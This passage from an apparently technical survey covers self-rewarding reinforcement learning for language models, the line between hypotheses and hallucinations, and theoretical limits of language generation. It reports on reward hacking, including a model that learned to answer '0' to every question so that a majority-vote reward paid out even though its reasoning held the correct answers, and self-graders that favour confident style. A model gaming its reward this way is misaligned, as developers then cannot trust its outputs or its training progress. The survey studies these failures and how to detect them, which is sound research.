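| Right answers to the other question | 30% | 12% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Average accuracy | 40% | 46% | 49% | 50% |

Average accuracy rises throughout, although the model is losing the right answer to one of the questions. Before training, a group of 32 outputs for that question almost always includes the right answer. After eight updates, only about 7% of groups do, so the model would recover the right answer only slowly even if the training signal switched to true answers.

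Accuracy in this example levels off at 50% instead of collapsing because the two questions don't affect each other. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so it can learn a behaviour that wins the vote on every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving an identical response to every problem. A model is likely to learn this shortcut when it is easier than solving the problems, which fits the earlier collapse on the harder set.

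They also trained the model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME without showing it the answers, and in that case accuracy levelled off without collapsing. They attribute this to the model soon giving consistent answers to nearly all 30. Once all 32 solutions to a problem get the same reward, that problem no longer changes the weights. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, so training continues to push it towards a general shortcut.

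### The model that answered 0 to everything

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, June 2025) warned that a model could fool a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Qwen2.5-3B learned to do this when trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Its scores rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

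The paper prints two outputs from step 846, one about a sucrose solution and the other about a moment of inertia. In both, the reasoning contains the correct answer (68.4 grams for the sucrose problem), but the final answer given is 0. Both outputs earned the full reward of 1.0 because all the samples agreed on 0.

The model could evidently still work out some answers, but it had stopped putting them on the final line, the only part the vote counted. Grading against an answer key would have given both outputs a reward of zero.

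In these experiments, majority voting worked only for models with extra pretraining on mathematics. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding self-certainty, a measure of how sharply the model's next-token probabilities favour some tokens over others. With that reward, performance collapsed in every setting they tested.

### Remedies and how well they work

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to find when accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at the same step. Early stopping therefore works, but it relies on a small set of correct answers that don't come from the model.

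Another remedy is to train on easy problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the third of DAPO where its answers agreed most with each other. Selecting these problems requires no true answers. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes, and it came close to the accuracy from training on the whole set with true answers. The reward soon settled at around 0.9, so the model could gain little by exploiting it, though the researchers say that longer training could still cause a collapse. This remedy also removes the questions on which the model's answers differ most, which would probably include one about an unexplained crack in an alloy.

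Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, changed where the labels come from. One version rewrites each question in different words, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. A model that gets a question wrong only because of its phrasing then loses the reward for that mistake. Another version takes the vote from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the model, which is updated at each step by

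teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · current model

If α were 0.99, the teacher would move 1% of the way toward the current model at each step, and would take on about 63% of a sudden change after 100 steps. The current model can therefore change its own labels only gradually. In *Co-rewarding*, α rises during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on MATH:

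| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Plain majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Reworded questions | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

*Co-rewarding* reports an average improvement of 3.31% over other self-rewarding methods across all the models and mathematics tests. In the table, rewording and the slow teacher each raise the average of the four tests by about 1.7 points over the plain vote, to the level reached with true answers. But both do slightly worse on AIME, the hardest test, and combining them does not raise the average further.

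Neither change removes the shortcut. A model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to the reworded question, and a slow teacher would eventually learn the same habit. The paper says its approach prevents collapse, and training stayed stable in its experiments, but a longer run could still collapse. Rewording also can't expose a misconception that doesn't depend on wording, such as a false textbook explanation of why the alloy cracks.

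*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* bases its reward on the reasoning as well as the final answer. After each step of a solution, the method compares the probability the model gives to that solution's final answer with the probabilities it gives to the answers from its other solutions. In correct solutions, the solution's own answer tends to become the most probable early and remain so, while in incorrect ones the most probable answer keeps changing for longer. With this reward, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% for a standard method using true answers. The reward might have caught the answers of 0 when they first appeared, since the reasoning supported different answers. But once every sample gives 0, there are no other answers to compare. The method adds a bonus for exploration partly to keep answers from becoming uniform.

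A developer can also prepare the model before reinforcement learning starts. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning. They kept only examples whose final answers were correct, which brought in outside information before any voting. The model then improved under a majority-vote reward, and improved more if it had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

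### Noticing when the right answer is disappearing

None of these remedies directly detects the loss of a correct minority answer, like the 30% in the worked example. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) come closest in *From the Inside Out*, where they tracked the share of outputs that gave the majority answer while Qwen2.5-7B trained on the 2024 AIME. The share rose much faster when the labels came from votes than when they were the true answers. With votes, it soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy stopped improving at around step 125.

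Their remedy reduces a question's influence on training when the model gives very few distinct answers to it. With 32 outputs, that would mean three or fewer. They combined this penalty with a vote weighted by the model's confidence. Compared with an ordinary vote, their best version raised accuracy from 22.1% to 23.5% on AIME, from 52.3% to 56.5% on AMC and from 80.4% to 81.5% on MATH-500. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the weighted vote.

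The penalty can slow the loss of a minority answer, but a developer can't tell from the number of distinct answers whether that answer was right. The model also gives few distinct answers to a question it has mastered, and the penalty doesn't apply when it gives ten different wrong answers. To detect the loss of right answers, a developer would need some questions with known answers, including ones on which the majority answer is wrong, and would have to check whether the right answer still appears in a large group of outputs. Average accuracy would not be enough, since it rose in the worked example while the right answer to one question vanished.

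### When wrong votes still improve the model

The worked example assumed that questions don't affect one another. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) argues that this assumption makes wrong votes look more harmful than they are. A reinforcement learning step adds together the weight changes from every question in a batch. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong votes.

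They write the update from votes as

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_true + E

where G_true is the update that true answers would give, β is the part of it that goes missing, and E is whatever points in unrelated directions. A positive β acts like a smaller step. Only E changes what the model learns, and its size relative to G_true is R, where

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong vote. An error has typical size s_e, and a true contribution has typical size s_g. ρ_e measures how far the errors point the same way from problem to problem, and ρ_g measures the same for the true contributions. As the batch grows, R shrinks towards zero if ρ_e is zero, however many votes are wrong, but a larger batch can't remove all of the error if ρ_e is above zero.

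This is because unrelated pushes mostly cancel. If 256 pushes of equal size point in random directions, their sum is only about 16 times as large as one push, but if they all point the same way, it is 256 times as large. The true contributions align only slightly, so the batch must be fairly large before they dominate, about 37 to 50 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base.

To test the argument, Wilson and colleagues calculated both updates from the same outputs, for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared directions by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for chance differences between batches, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for every model. They then corrupted true labels on purpose, either at random or by a rule that favoured short outputs over long ones:

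| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from sampling error. Random mistakes did not change the direction, but an equal number of mistakes with a common pattern eventually reversed it.

Training on majority votes could correct wrong majority answers. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

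This doesn't contradict the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Wilson and colleagues examined only the first 20 steps, with 256 problems per step. That is 5,120 problems, fewer than Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen when it peaked. Shafayat and colleagues also used only 16 problems per step, which may be too few for errors to cancel. The two studies used different models and problems, so neither comparison is exact. Even in Wilson and colleagues' short run, errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Training on true answers worked better than training on votes. Over 20 steps, it raised the accuracy of a 64-output vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes.

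The two papers disagree about taking labels from a fixed copy of the original model. Shafayat and colleagues found that these labels kept training stable and gave about the same performance. Wilson and colleagues found that they were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but delivered far less of the useful update. Fixed labels may make each training step less effective but prevent the runaway agreement that ruins a long run. Nobody has tested both effects in one experiment.

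The argument holds only if a model's errors are specific to individual problems and training keeps drawing on new and varied problems. Wilson and colleagues expect the argument to fail for widely shared misconceptions. If the accepted theory of why metals crack in the cold is wrong, votes based on it will be wrong in the same direction on the alloy question and every similar one.

### Why the gains level off

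The solver-verifier account treats one model as two. The solver is the model answering once, and the verifier is the same model judging, here by a vote over many outputs. Training moves the solver towards the verifier, so progress depends on the gap between them. In the simplest version, the verifier's accuracy V stays fixed, the solver's accuracy S improves at a rate k(V − S), and the gap shrinks exponentially:

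V − S(t) = (V − S(0)) · e^(−kt)

In the worked example, the majority answer is right on one of the two questions, so V is 50%. Average accuracy rises from 40% towards that ceiling, with each step generally smaller than the last.

Wilson and colleagues' measurements fit the account well. After 20 steps of training on votes, single answers on MATH-500 had become 23.7 points more accurate, but the 64-output vote had improved by only 2.6 points, leaving the solver nearly as accurate as the verifier. Training on true answers improved single answers by 26.2 points and the vote by 9.9, so an outside check also raised the limit set by the verifier.

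Training on majority votes can also make the votes more accurate, so their initial accuracy is not a fixed ceiling. Wilson and colleagues cite TTRL, another majority-vote method, which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-output vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate than the original vote. Learning on some questions must have improved the votes on others. But once the outputs agree on nearly every question, single answers are about as accurate as the vote, and the reward can no longer improve the model, even where the shared answer is wrong.

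### Models that grade their own open-ended answers

No two essays or explanations are identical, so a program can't count votes on them. A self-rewarding language model instead grades its own responses, and training makes the higher-graded ones more probable. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal of this kind by Yuan and colleagues. Grading can reward good answers that share no wording, but it can also favour a style. If the model gives higher grades to longer or more confident responses, it will do so on every prompt, so these errors don't average out across prompts.

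Wilson and colleagues used mathematics, where the true answers are known, to measure how far rewards with such preferences depart from the right direction. A learned reward model had a cosine of 0.98 with that direction, compared with 0.90 for a reward based on the model's own confidence and −0.42 for a reward based on length. Even the small bias in a reward with a cosine of 0.98 can matter over many steps, because constant bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random errors grow only with its square root.

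A developer grading explanations of the cracked alloy would have no true answers with which to detect the drift. Yang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator may adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. The developer could see grades rise because the explanations had become more confidently worded, with no change in how many were true.

### Gains that appear even with random rewards

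Some reported gains may have little to do with the judgement being rewarded. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that random or incorrect rewards sometimes improve a model as much as rewards based on true answers. Wilson and colleagues add that Qwen models in particular benefit from rewards unrelated to correctness, and they acknowledge this as a limitation of their own training runs, all of which used a Qwen model. Their account doesn't explain such gains, because a random reward has no consistent direction in their measurements, and the cause remains unsettled. They also mention that contamination, where test problems were already in the training data, could produce misleading gains.

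The results from *Co-rewarding* also call for caution. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4% on the competition problems in MATH500 but only 27.8% on GSM8K, which has much easier school problems. Rewards for majority agreement, self-certainty and low uncertainty each raised the GSM8K score above 80%. The model could probably already solve many of these easier problems and failed for some other reason, such as not giving its answer in the expected form. Almost any training that fixed such a habit would produce a large gain.

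Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern with true answers. Training on only eight problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by 29.7 points, but Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's by only 10.8. A model can't learn much mathematics from eight problems, so most of the larger gain must have come from abilities the model already had. An experiment therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards, and at least one model from outside the Qwen family, to show that a model's own judgement caused an improvement.

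## How does a new hypothesis differ from a factual error?

The filters described so far sort outputs into right and wrong, but an untested explanation of why an alloy cracks doesn't belong in either group yet. It could be a hypothesis, a claim offered as a conjecture that existing evidence doesn't settle but a test could support or refute. Some researchers count every new hypothesis as a hallucination.

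### Are all new hypotheses hallucinations?

In *MOOSE-Chem*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a system that uses a language model to propose chemistry hypotheses. They argue that "all novel hypotheses come from the class of hallucination" because nobody has observed them before.

The argument works if a hallucination is anything absent from the training data, but that definition covers much more than hypotheses. The sum 48,213 + 7,946 = 56,159 is correct, yet it may never have appeared in any training text. Biologists also use "hallucinated" for proteins that are designed by neural networks and don't exist in nature. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites laboratory tests in which such proteins were stable and functional. A protein design isn't a false statement, so "hallucinated" means little more than "new" here.

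The argument fails if a hallucination is a falsehood presented as fact, which is how Kalai and colleagues use the word. The test set in *MOOSE-Chem*, 51 chemistry papers published in 2024, contains counterexamples. The model, GPT-4o, had training data only up to October 2023, so if it proposes a result that one of those papers confirmed, the proposal is new to the model but not false.

Even being absent from the training data is a matter of degree. *MOOSE-Chem* assumes that most chemistry hypotheses combine a known research background with one to three other pieces of knowledge that nobody had connected to it. One of the 51 papers combines ruthenium, a nitrogen-doped electrode and heavy water to add deuterium to ring-shaped molecules. Each ingredient was already in the literature, and only the combination was new. A false birthday also combines familiar parts, a name and a date, in a new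 way, so novelty can't distinguish a hypothesis from an error. They differ in whether existing evidence already settles the claim, as it does for the birthday.

### Three questions about a statement

A developer can sort statements by asking three questions:

1. Does existing evidence settle the statement, either for or against?
2. Does the text offer it as a fact or as a conjecture?
3. Could a test refute it?

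Suppose a model writes four sentences about Drellivan, an invented drug for high blood pressure. (The evidence in the table is invented too.)

| Sentence | Existing evidence | Could a test refute it? | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drellivan lowers blood pressure." | Two large trials support it | Yes | Store it as a fact |
| "Drellivan prevents migraines." | Two large trials found no effect | Yes, and the trials did | Drop it, or store a correction |
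| "Hask and Brenwick (2021) showed that Drellivan halves the risk of stroke." | The paper doesn't exist, and no trial has counted strokes | Yes: a search for the citation, a trial for the stroke claim | Drop the citation and judge the stroke claim separately |
| "Drellivan works by blocking a potassium channel in artery walls." | None either way | Yes, in mice that lack the channel | Relabel it as a conjecture |

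The second question has the same answer for all four sentences because each appears as plain fact in the model's output, although only the first should be stated that way.

If the developer only drops the migraine claim, the next model isn't trained against it and may keep confirming it, as Davidson and colleagues' models did with outdated answers. Storing "two trials found that Drellivan does not prevent migraines" might work better.

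The sentence with the citation makes two claims. The first, that the cited paper exists, is known to be false, and adding "perhaps" would not make the citation useful. The second no longer has a source, but it could still be true because lower blood pressure generally reduces the risk of stroke. A developer could keep the second claim as a conjecture that no trial has tested.

A better training example about the mechanism would be: "Nobody has tested how Drellivan works. One proposal is that it blocks a potassium channel in artery walls. If so, it should have no effect in mice that lack the channel." An effect in those mice would count against the proposal. No result could count against "Drellivan restores the body's natural balance", so it is not a hypothesis, but a filter that removed only contradicted claims would keep it.

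Real outputs often mix hypotheses with factual claims. In one example from *MOOSE-Chem*, GPT-4o proposed putting ruthenium particles in nitrogen-doped graphene, which is close to the published deuterium method. It also specified a nitrogen level of 12–14% and a membrane with 98% selectivity for deuterium, gave no source for either number, and stated that the system "will" work. An expert thought the nitrogen level was worth investigating. Rejecting the whole proposal would discard a good idea, while accepting it would store two unsupported numbers as facts, so the filter has to assess each claim separately.

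### How a good conjecture becomes an error

If the training set contains "Drellivan works by blocking a potassium channel", the next model learns to state the mechanism as confidently as it states the trial results. Nothing in the sentence shows that the mechanism is a guess, while the trial results rest on evidence.

Suppose a filter keeps 1,000 proposed mechanisms, each with a one-in-ten chance of being right. If the developer stores them as assertions, about 900 of the sentences are false. Storing them as untested proposals makes all 1,000 sentences true, because somebody has proposed each mechanism and nobody has tested it. The filter's precision rises from 10% to 100%, although nobody has found out which mechanisms are right.

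The plain version also causes problems when the next model acts as the filter. If that model has learned the potassium-channel mechanism as a fact, it may reject a rival mechanism as an error, even though the rival could be correct.

Labels that mark claims as conjectures can disappear over several rounds of training. Developers often have models rephrase training text, and the new version may leave out a phrase such as "one untested proposal is that". If one rewrite in ten dropped the label and none restored it, 41% of the conjectures would be stated as fact after five rounds and 65% after ten. A developer could prevent this by recording the status of each claim separately and generating each round's training text from that record instead of from the previous round's text. Each status also needs a date, because a claim that is untested now may be tested later.

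A model could also exploit a filter that accepted every claim worded as a conjecture, because training would teach it to put "perhaps" in front of everything. "Perhaps Drellivan prevents migraines" still contradicts two trials, so the filter has to check the evidence whatever the wording.

It is uncertain how well such labels survive training. *MOOSE-Chem* prompts an existing model rather than training one on its hypotheses. Even training on new facts needs care, because fine-tuning on novel information can lower hallucination rates at first and raise them later, according to a finding cited by Kalai and colleagues.

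### Definitions of "valuable" and "intelligent" hallucinations

Some researchers have tried to define a useful kind of hallucination instead of giving hypotheses a separate name. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, use two sets of propositions. If p contains those that hold in reality and q contains those that people could realise, then valuable hallucinations are

¬p ∩ q

or propositions that are not real now but could become so. Their example is a design for a building that doesn't exist but that someone could build.

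The definition suits inventions but not discoveries. Drellivan either blocks the potassium channel or it doesn't. If it does, the statement that it does is already true, so it is not a hallucination. If it doesn't, no amount of work can make the statement true. The mechanism falls outside the definition in both cases, and so does any explanation of the cracked alloy. Chen and Wang sometimes use "non-realistic" to mean only that nobody can verify a statement yet. That reading would include the mechanism, but it would also count some true statements as hallucinations.

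Chen and Wang tested whether better prompts would increase the share of valuable hallucinations. They gave Qwen2.5 450 questions from HalluQA, a benchmark for hallucinations, first with a plain prompt and then with one that asked for reasoning, a confidence level and supporting information. Human judges found 124 hallucinations with the plain prompt and 101 with the second. Eight were valuable each time, so the valuable share rose from 6.45% to 7.92% only because the model produced fewer worthless ones.

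*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* introduces a larger test, HIC-Bench, with 100 open-ended tasks in ten fields, such as designing a bulletproof vest inspired by natural materials. Six models each gave ten answers per task, with a limit of 70 tokens. An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 out of 5 for both originality and value, and at least 3 for feasibility. A "defective hallucination" contains a factual error, breaks scientific principles or fails to address the task.

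An answer can be classed as intelligent or defective whether or not it states a falsehood. One intelligent example proposes roads over which cars with superconducting plates would hover, which is a design rather than a false claim about existing roads. One defective example states that working with local governments can help a project comply with regulations, which is probably true, but the task was to design a vehicle technology.

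Two of the six models under test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, also do the scoring. Human reviewers also classified 600 answers in the field of artificial intelligence. They found 13.0% intelligent and 4.2% defective, compared with 14.8% and 3.8% for the scoring models. For the intelligent category, the paper reports that the models' precision was 85.4% and that they found 87.4% of the answers the reviewers had chosen. These figures are inconsistent, because the first implies that both sides agreed on about 76 answers and the second implies about 68. Even strong agreement would show only that people and models have similar impressions of an idea, because nobody built or tested the proposals.

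The benchmark also compared prompts. The strict prompt specified novelty, value, feasibility and logical rigour. The relaxed prompt specified only novelty and value, and another combined the strict prompt with short summaries of relevant Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Strict prompt | Relaxed prompt | Strict prompt with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9% intelligent, 5.0% defective | 8.3%, 2.6% | 1.7%, 3.5% |
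| GPT-4o | 9.6% intelligent, 1.3% defective | 18.6%, 0.5% | 7.9%, 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% intelligent, 1.2% defective | 71.1%, 0.3% | 49.0%, 0.2% |

In all six models, the relaxed prompt produced more intelligent answers and fewer defective ones, while the Wikipedia summaries reduced both. If the judges are right, originality doesn't have to come with more errors. But the relaxed prompt also lowered the average feasibility score of every model, and 70 tokens leave little room to give evidence or describe a test.

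The overall score makes comparisons even harder. An intelligent answer earns 0.6 points, an ordinary one 0.4 and a defective one nothing. A model that gave only ordinary, accurate answers would score 40%, more than the 38.6% GPT-4o-mini scored with the strict prompt.

If used to filter training data, these scores would let through ideas that two models rate highly, without recording whether anyone has tested them. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* warns users not to mistake intelligent hallucinations for facts, and a model trained on them without labels could make the same mistake.

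### The heliocentrism analogy

*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) defends hallucinations with an example from history. Scholars at first dismissed the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun as a factual error, but Copernicus's model later transformed astronomy. The survey suggests that a language model's apparent errors could also lead to new ideas.

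This famous example may have been chosen because the rejected claim turned out to be right. It shows that experts sometimes reject true claims, but a developer needs to know what proportion of rejected claims are true. If scholars rejected 1,000 claims and one was true, a filter that followed the scholars would make one mistake, while a filter that accepted every claim would make 999. Estimating the proportion would require a list of claims that experts had rejected by some date, compiled without regard to what happened later.

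Copernicus's model also differed from a made-up birthday because he reasoned his way to it and others could test it. He calculated the positions of the planets, which other astronomers could compare with the sky. Critics pointed out that nearby stars should appear to shift if the Earth moved, and they saw no shift. The shift was too small for their instruments, and astronomers did not measure it until the 1830s. The model was therefore a testable conjecture that the evidence of the time did not settle, though many experts thought it did.

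This exposes a weakness in the first of the three questions. A filter that treats expert consensus as settled evidence would have rejected Copernicus. The scoring instructions in *MOOSE-Chem* have a similar problem. GPT-4o gives a hypothesis 5 points for validity if theory strongly supports it and 1 point if the hypothesis contradicts well-established principles. It gives 5 points for novelty if the hypothesis would force chemists to overhaul existing theories. A chemical equivalent of heliocentrism would score 5 for novelty but probably very low for validity. One partial remedy is to record the observations that contradict a claim separately from the theories that merely make it look unlikely.

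Jiang and colleagues also compare hallucinations with Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. But Fleming observed mould killing bacteria in his dish, whereas a model's mistake is only a claim that someone still has to test in a laboratory.

### Does reducing hallucination make models less creative?

If useful ideas and errors had the same source, methods that reduce hallucination should also reduce creativity. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected this result and tested three methods:

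- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and then revise.
- DoLa compares the word predictions of the model's final layer with those of an earlier layer, and favours words that become more probable between the two.
- Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt.

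They used two kinds of task. NeoCoder consists of 199 programming problems with increasingly strict limits on which techniques a program may use. Its measure of novelty is the share of techniques in a model's program that do not occur in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. CS4 asks for stories that satisfy up to 39 requirements, and its measure of novelty is the variety of word sequences. The researchers ran every setting three times, with five models on NeoCoder and three of the same models on CS4. These were the changes in novelty compared with no method at all:

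| Method | Programs (NeoCoder) | Stories (CS4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for LLaMA 1B, +2% to +4% for LLaMA 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B, −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for LLaMA 1B and 8B, about +2% for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | About −8% for LLaMA 1B, −3% to −2% for the other two |
| RAG | Between −5% and +3%, with no clear direction | Not tested |

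The methods had little effect on whether programs and stories met their requirements, which was measured separately. One method increased novelty, another reduced it and most of the effects were small, so the experiment doesn't support a general trade-off.

However, the NeoCoder formula counts an unusual technique even if the program fails its tests, so some of the extra novelty may come from programs that don't work. Banerjee and colleagues reported how each method affected creativity, but not how much it reduced hallucination on these tasks. They also did not establish whether the gains from Chain of Verification came from the questions or simply from a second attempt. RAG may have had little effect because its documents were coding tutorials and reference works, which were poorly suited to the problems.

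Banerjee and colleagues investigated DoLa further by training probes to predict from a model's activations whether it was about to write an unusual program. Early layers predicted this better than later ones, which could explain why contrasting the final layer with an early one reduces novelty. When they strengthened the five most predictive layers and weakened the five least predictive, novelty rose without a loss of correctness. So a model may become more inventive without making more errors. But they acknowledge that programs and stories are only stand-ins for scientific hypotheses.

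### Rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty

Labels on training text help only if the next model is rewarded for using them. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage models to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

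p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering when the threshold is 50%. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points and the same model loses 0.6 points on average, so it should admit that it doesn't know. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues propose this rule for benchmarks, but a developer could also use it as a reward in training. It would penalise the false birthdays and the invented citation. It would also discourage conjectures. At a threshold of 50%, an explanation of the alloy with a 10% chance of being right would lose 0.8 points on average, so the model would learn to say "I don't know" instead and might stop producing hypotheses altogether. The rule has no category for a claim that the model openly presents as a conjecture.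 A developer would need to add one, and reward such claims for being testable and consistent with known observations.

The rule also requires known answers, so anything the model learns from it would have to carry over from settled questions to open ones. A model's stated confidence may be a poor starting point. Chen and Wang found almost no correlation (0.009) between Qwen2.5's stated confidence and the quality of its answers.

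### An invented term in a published paper

Chen and Wang also give an example of how an invented term can enter the scientific record. When someone asked a model to explain the use of "CCCC formulas" in chemistry, it wrote a detailed account in which the letters stood for Concentration, Composition, Cross-Interaction and Curvature. They acknowledge that no such formulas exist in the scientific literature, but still present the answer as a valuable hallucination because it is internally consistent and might inspire research in thermodynamics or chemical engineering.

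The three questions give a different result here. A literature search shows that chemists don't use CCCC formulas, yet the model presented them as established knowledge. A developer should remove the claim that chemists already use them, but could extract any specific relationship in the answer, such as one between curvature and concentration, and store it as an untested proposal.

The term "CCCC formulas" now appears in a paper that a developer might include in a training set. Chen and Wang clearly describe the formulas as invented, so a model trained on the whole passage could learn that too. But a program that splits papers into short blocks might separate the description from the warning, and a model that rephrases the passage might omit the warning. Kalai and colleagues note that models can reproduce factual errors from their training text. A later model could then explain CCCC formulas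 to a chemist and appear to have a source in the literature. A filter that only searched the literature for the term would find it.

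## Can any filter admit everything new and true while rejecting everything false?

A literature search can catch an invented term, but it can't show whether an untested claim is true. A perfect filter would have to do both, admitting every true statement, including those nobody has written down yet, and rejecting every false one. Language generation in the limit is a branch of theory about how close a learner could come to this with unlimited computing power and only examples to learn from.

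### A game between a learner and an adversary

In this theory, a "language" is any set of valid statements, such as all grammatical sentences or all true claims about alloys. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a game in which an imaginary adversary makes the learner's task as hard as the rules allow:

1. Both players know a list of candidate languages. The list may be infinite, and every language on it contains infinitely many statements.
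2. The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target.
3. At each step, the adversary shows the learner one valid statement. It may choose any order, but every valid statement must appear eventually.
4. The learner replies with a statement it has not been shown. Nobody tells it whether the reply is valid.

The learner can check whether a statement belongs to any given candidate, but it isn't told which candidate is the target. It succeeds if all its replies are valid from some finite step onward, though it never learns which step that is.

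Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, suggest viewing each candidate as a possible world. In one world, impurities between the crystals make the alloy crack, and in another, something else does. Each world determines which statements are true, and all the examples come from the real one. These papers use "hallucination" for any output outside the target language, whether or not the model presents it as fact.

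### New valid statements are always possible

Choosing the first candidate on the list that fits all the examples fails when that candidate is too large. If the target is the even numbers and "all whole numbers" comes earlier on the list, no even number will ever contradict "all whole numbers", so the learner may keep naming odd numbers forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method prefers smaller candidates. They call a candidate critical if it fits every example so far and lies entirely inside each earlier candidate that also fits. At step t, the learner looks at the first t candidates, takes the last critical one and names a member of it that the adversary has not shown. Suppose the list is (1) all positive whole numbers, (2) multiples of 3, (3) even numbers and (4) multiples of 4, and the target is the even numbers:

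| Step | Number shown | Last critical candidate | Learner's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | All positive whole numbers | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 8 | All positive whole numbers | 1 (wrong) |
| 3 | 20 | Even numbers | 2 (right) |
| 4 | 4 | Multiples of 4 | 16 (right) |
| 5 | 6 | Even numbers | 2 (right) |

At step 4 the learner uses the wrong candidate, but its reply is valid because every multiple of 4 is even. The general proof works the same way. Any candidate listed before the target that lacks part of it is ruled out when the adversary shows one of the missing statements. Once all such candidates are gone, the target is always critical, and every later critical candidate is a subset of it. The learner can then produce new valid statements forever. This holds for any list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

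Identification, the older problem of naming the target, is much harder. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that valid examples alone are not enough to solve it, even for some simple lists. Few lists allow identification, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which ones do.

### Covering all of them is not

The method stays valid by switching to smaller sets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the learner may end up using ever thinner parts of the target, and ask whether some loss of breadth is unavoidable.

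An example with whole numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose the target is either all whole numbers from −n upwards, for some n, or all whole numbers with no lower limit. After seeing −3, 5 and 12, a learner can safely name 13, 14 and every larger number. To achieve full breadth, it must also decide whether to include −4 and everything below. Including those numbers is an error if the target starts at −3. If there is no lower limit, a learner that leaves them out misses infinitely many valid numbers. However many valid examples the learner sees, it faces the same choice about the numbers below the lowest one.

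In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that this happens for every list that does not allow identification. They require a model's range, meaning everything it has some chance of writing, to match the unseen part of the target exactly. No model that writes one token at a time can achieve this from valid examples alone, whatever its architecture. The proof shows that if a model had such a range, anyone could test whether it was able to write a given statement and so learn which statements were invalid, which would make identification possible.

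Later work removed the restriction to certain kinds of model. Kalavasis and colleagues credit *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) with the first list on which no generator of any kind can combine validity and breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that, for models whose range eventually stops changing, covering all but a finite number of valid statements is as hard as covering all of them.

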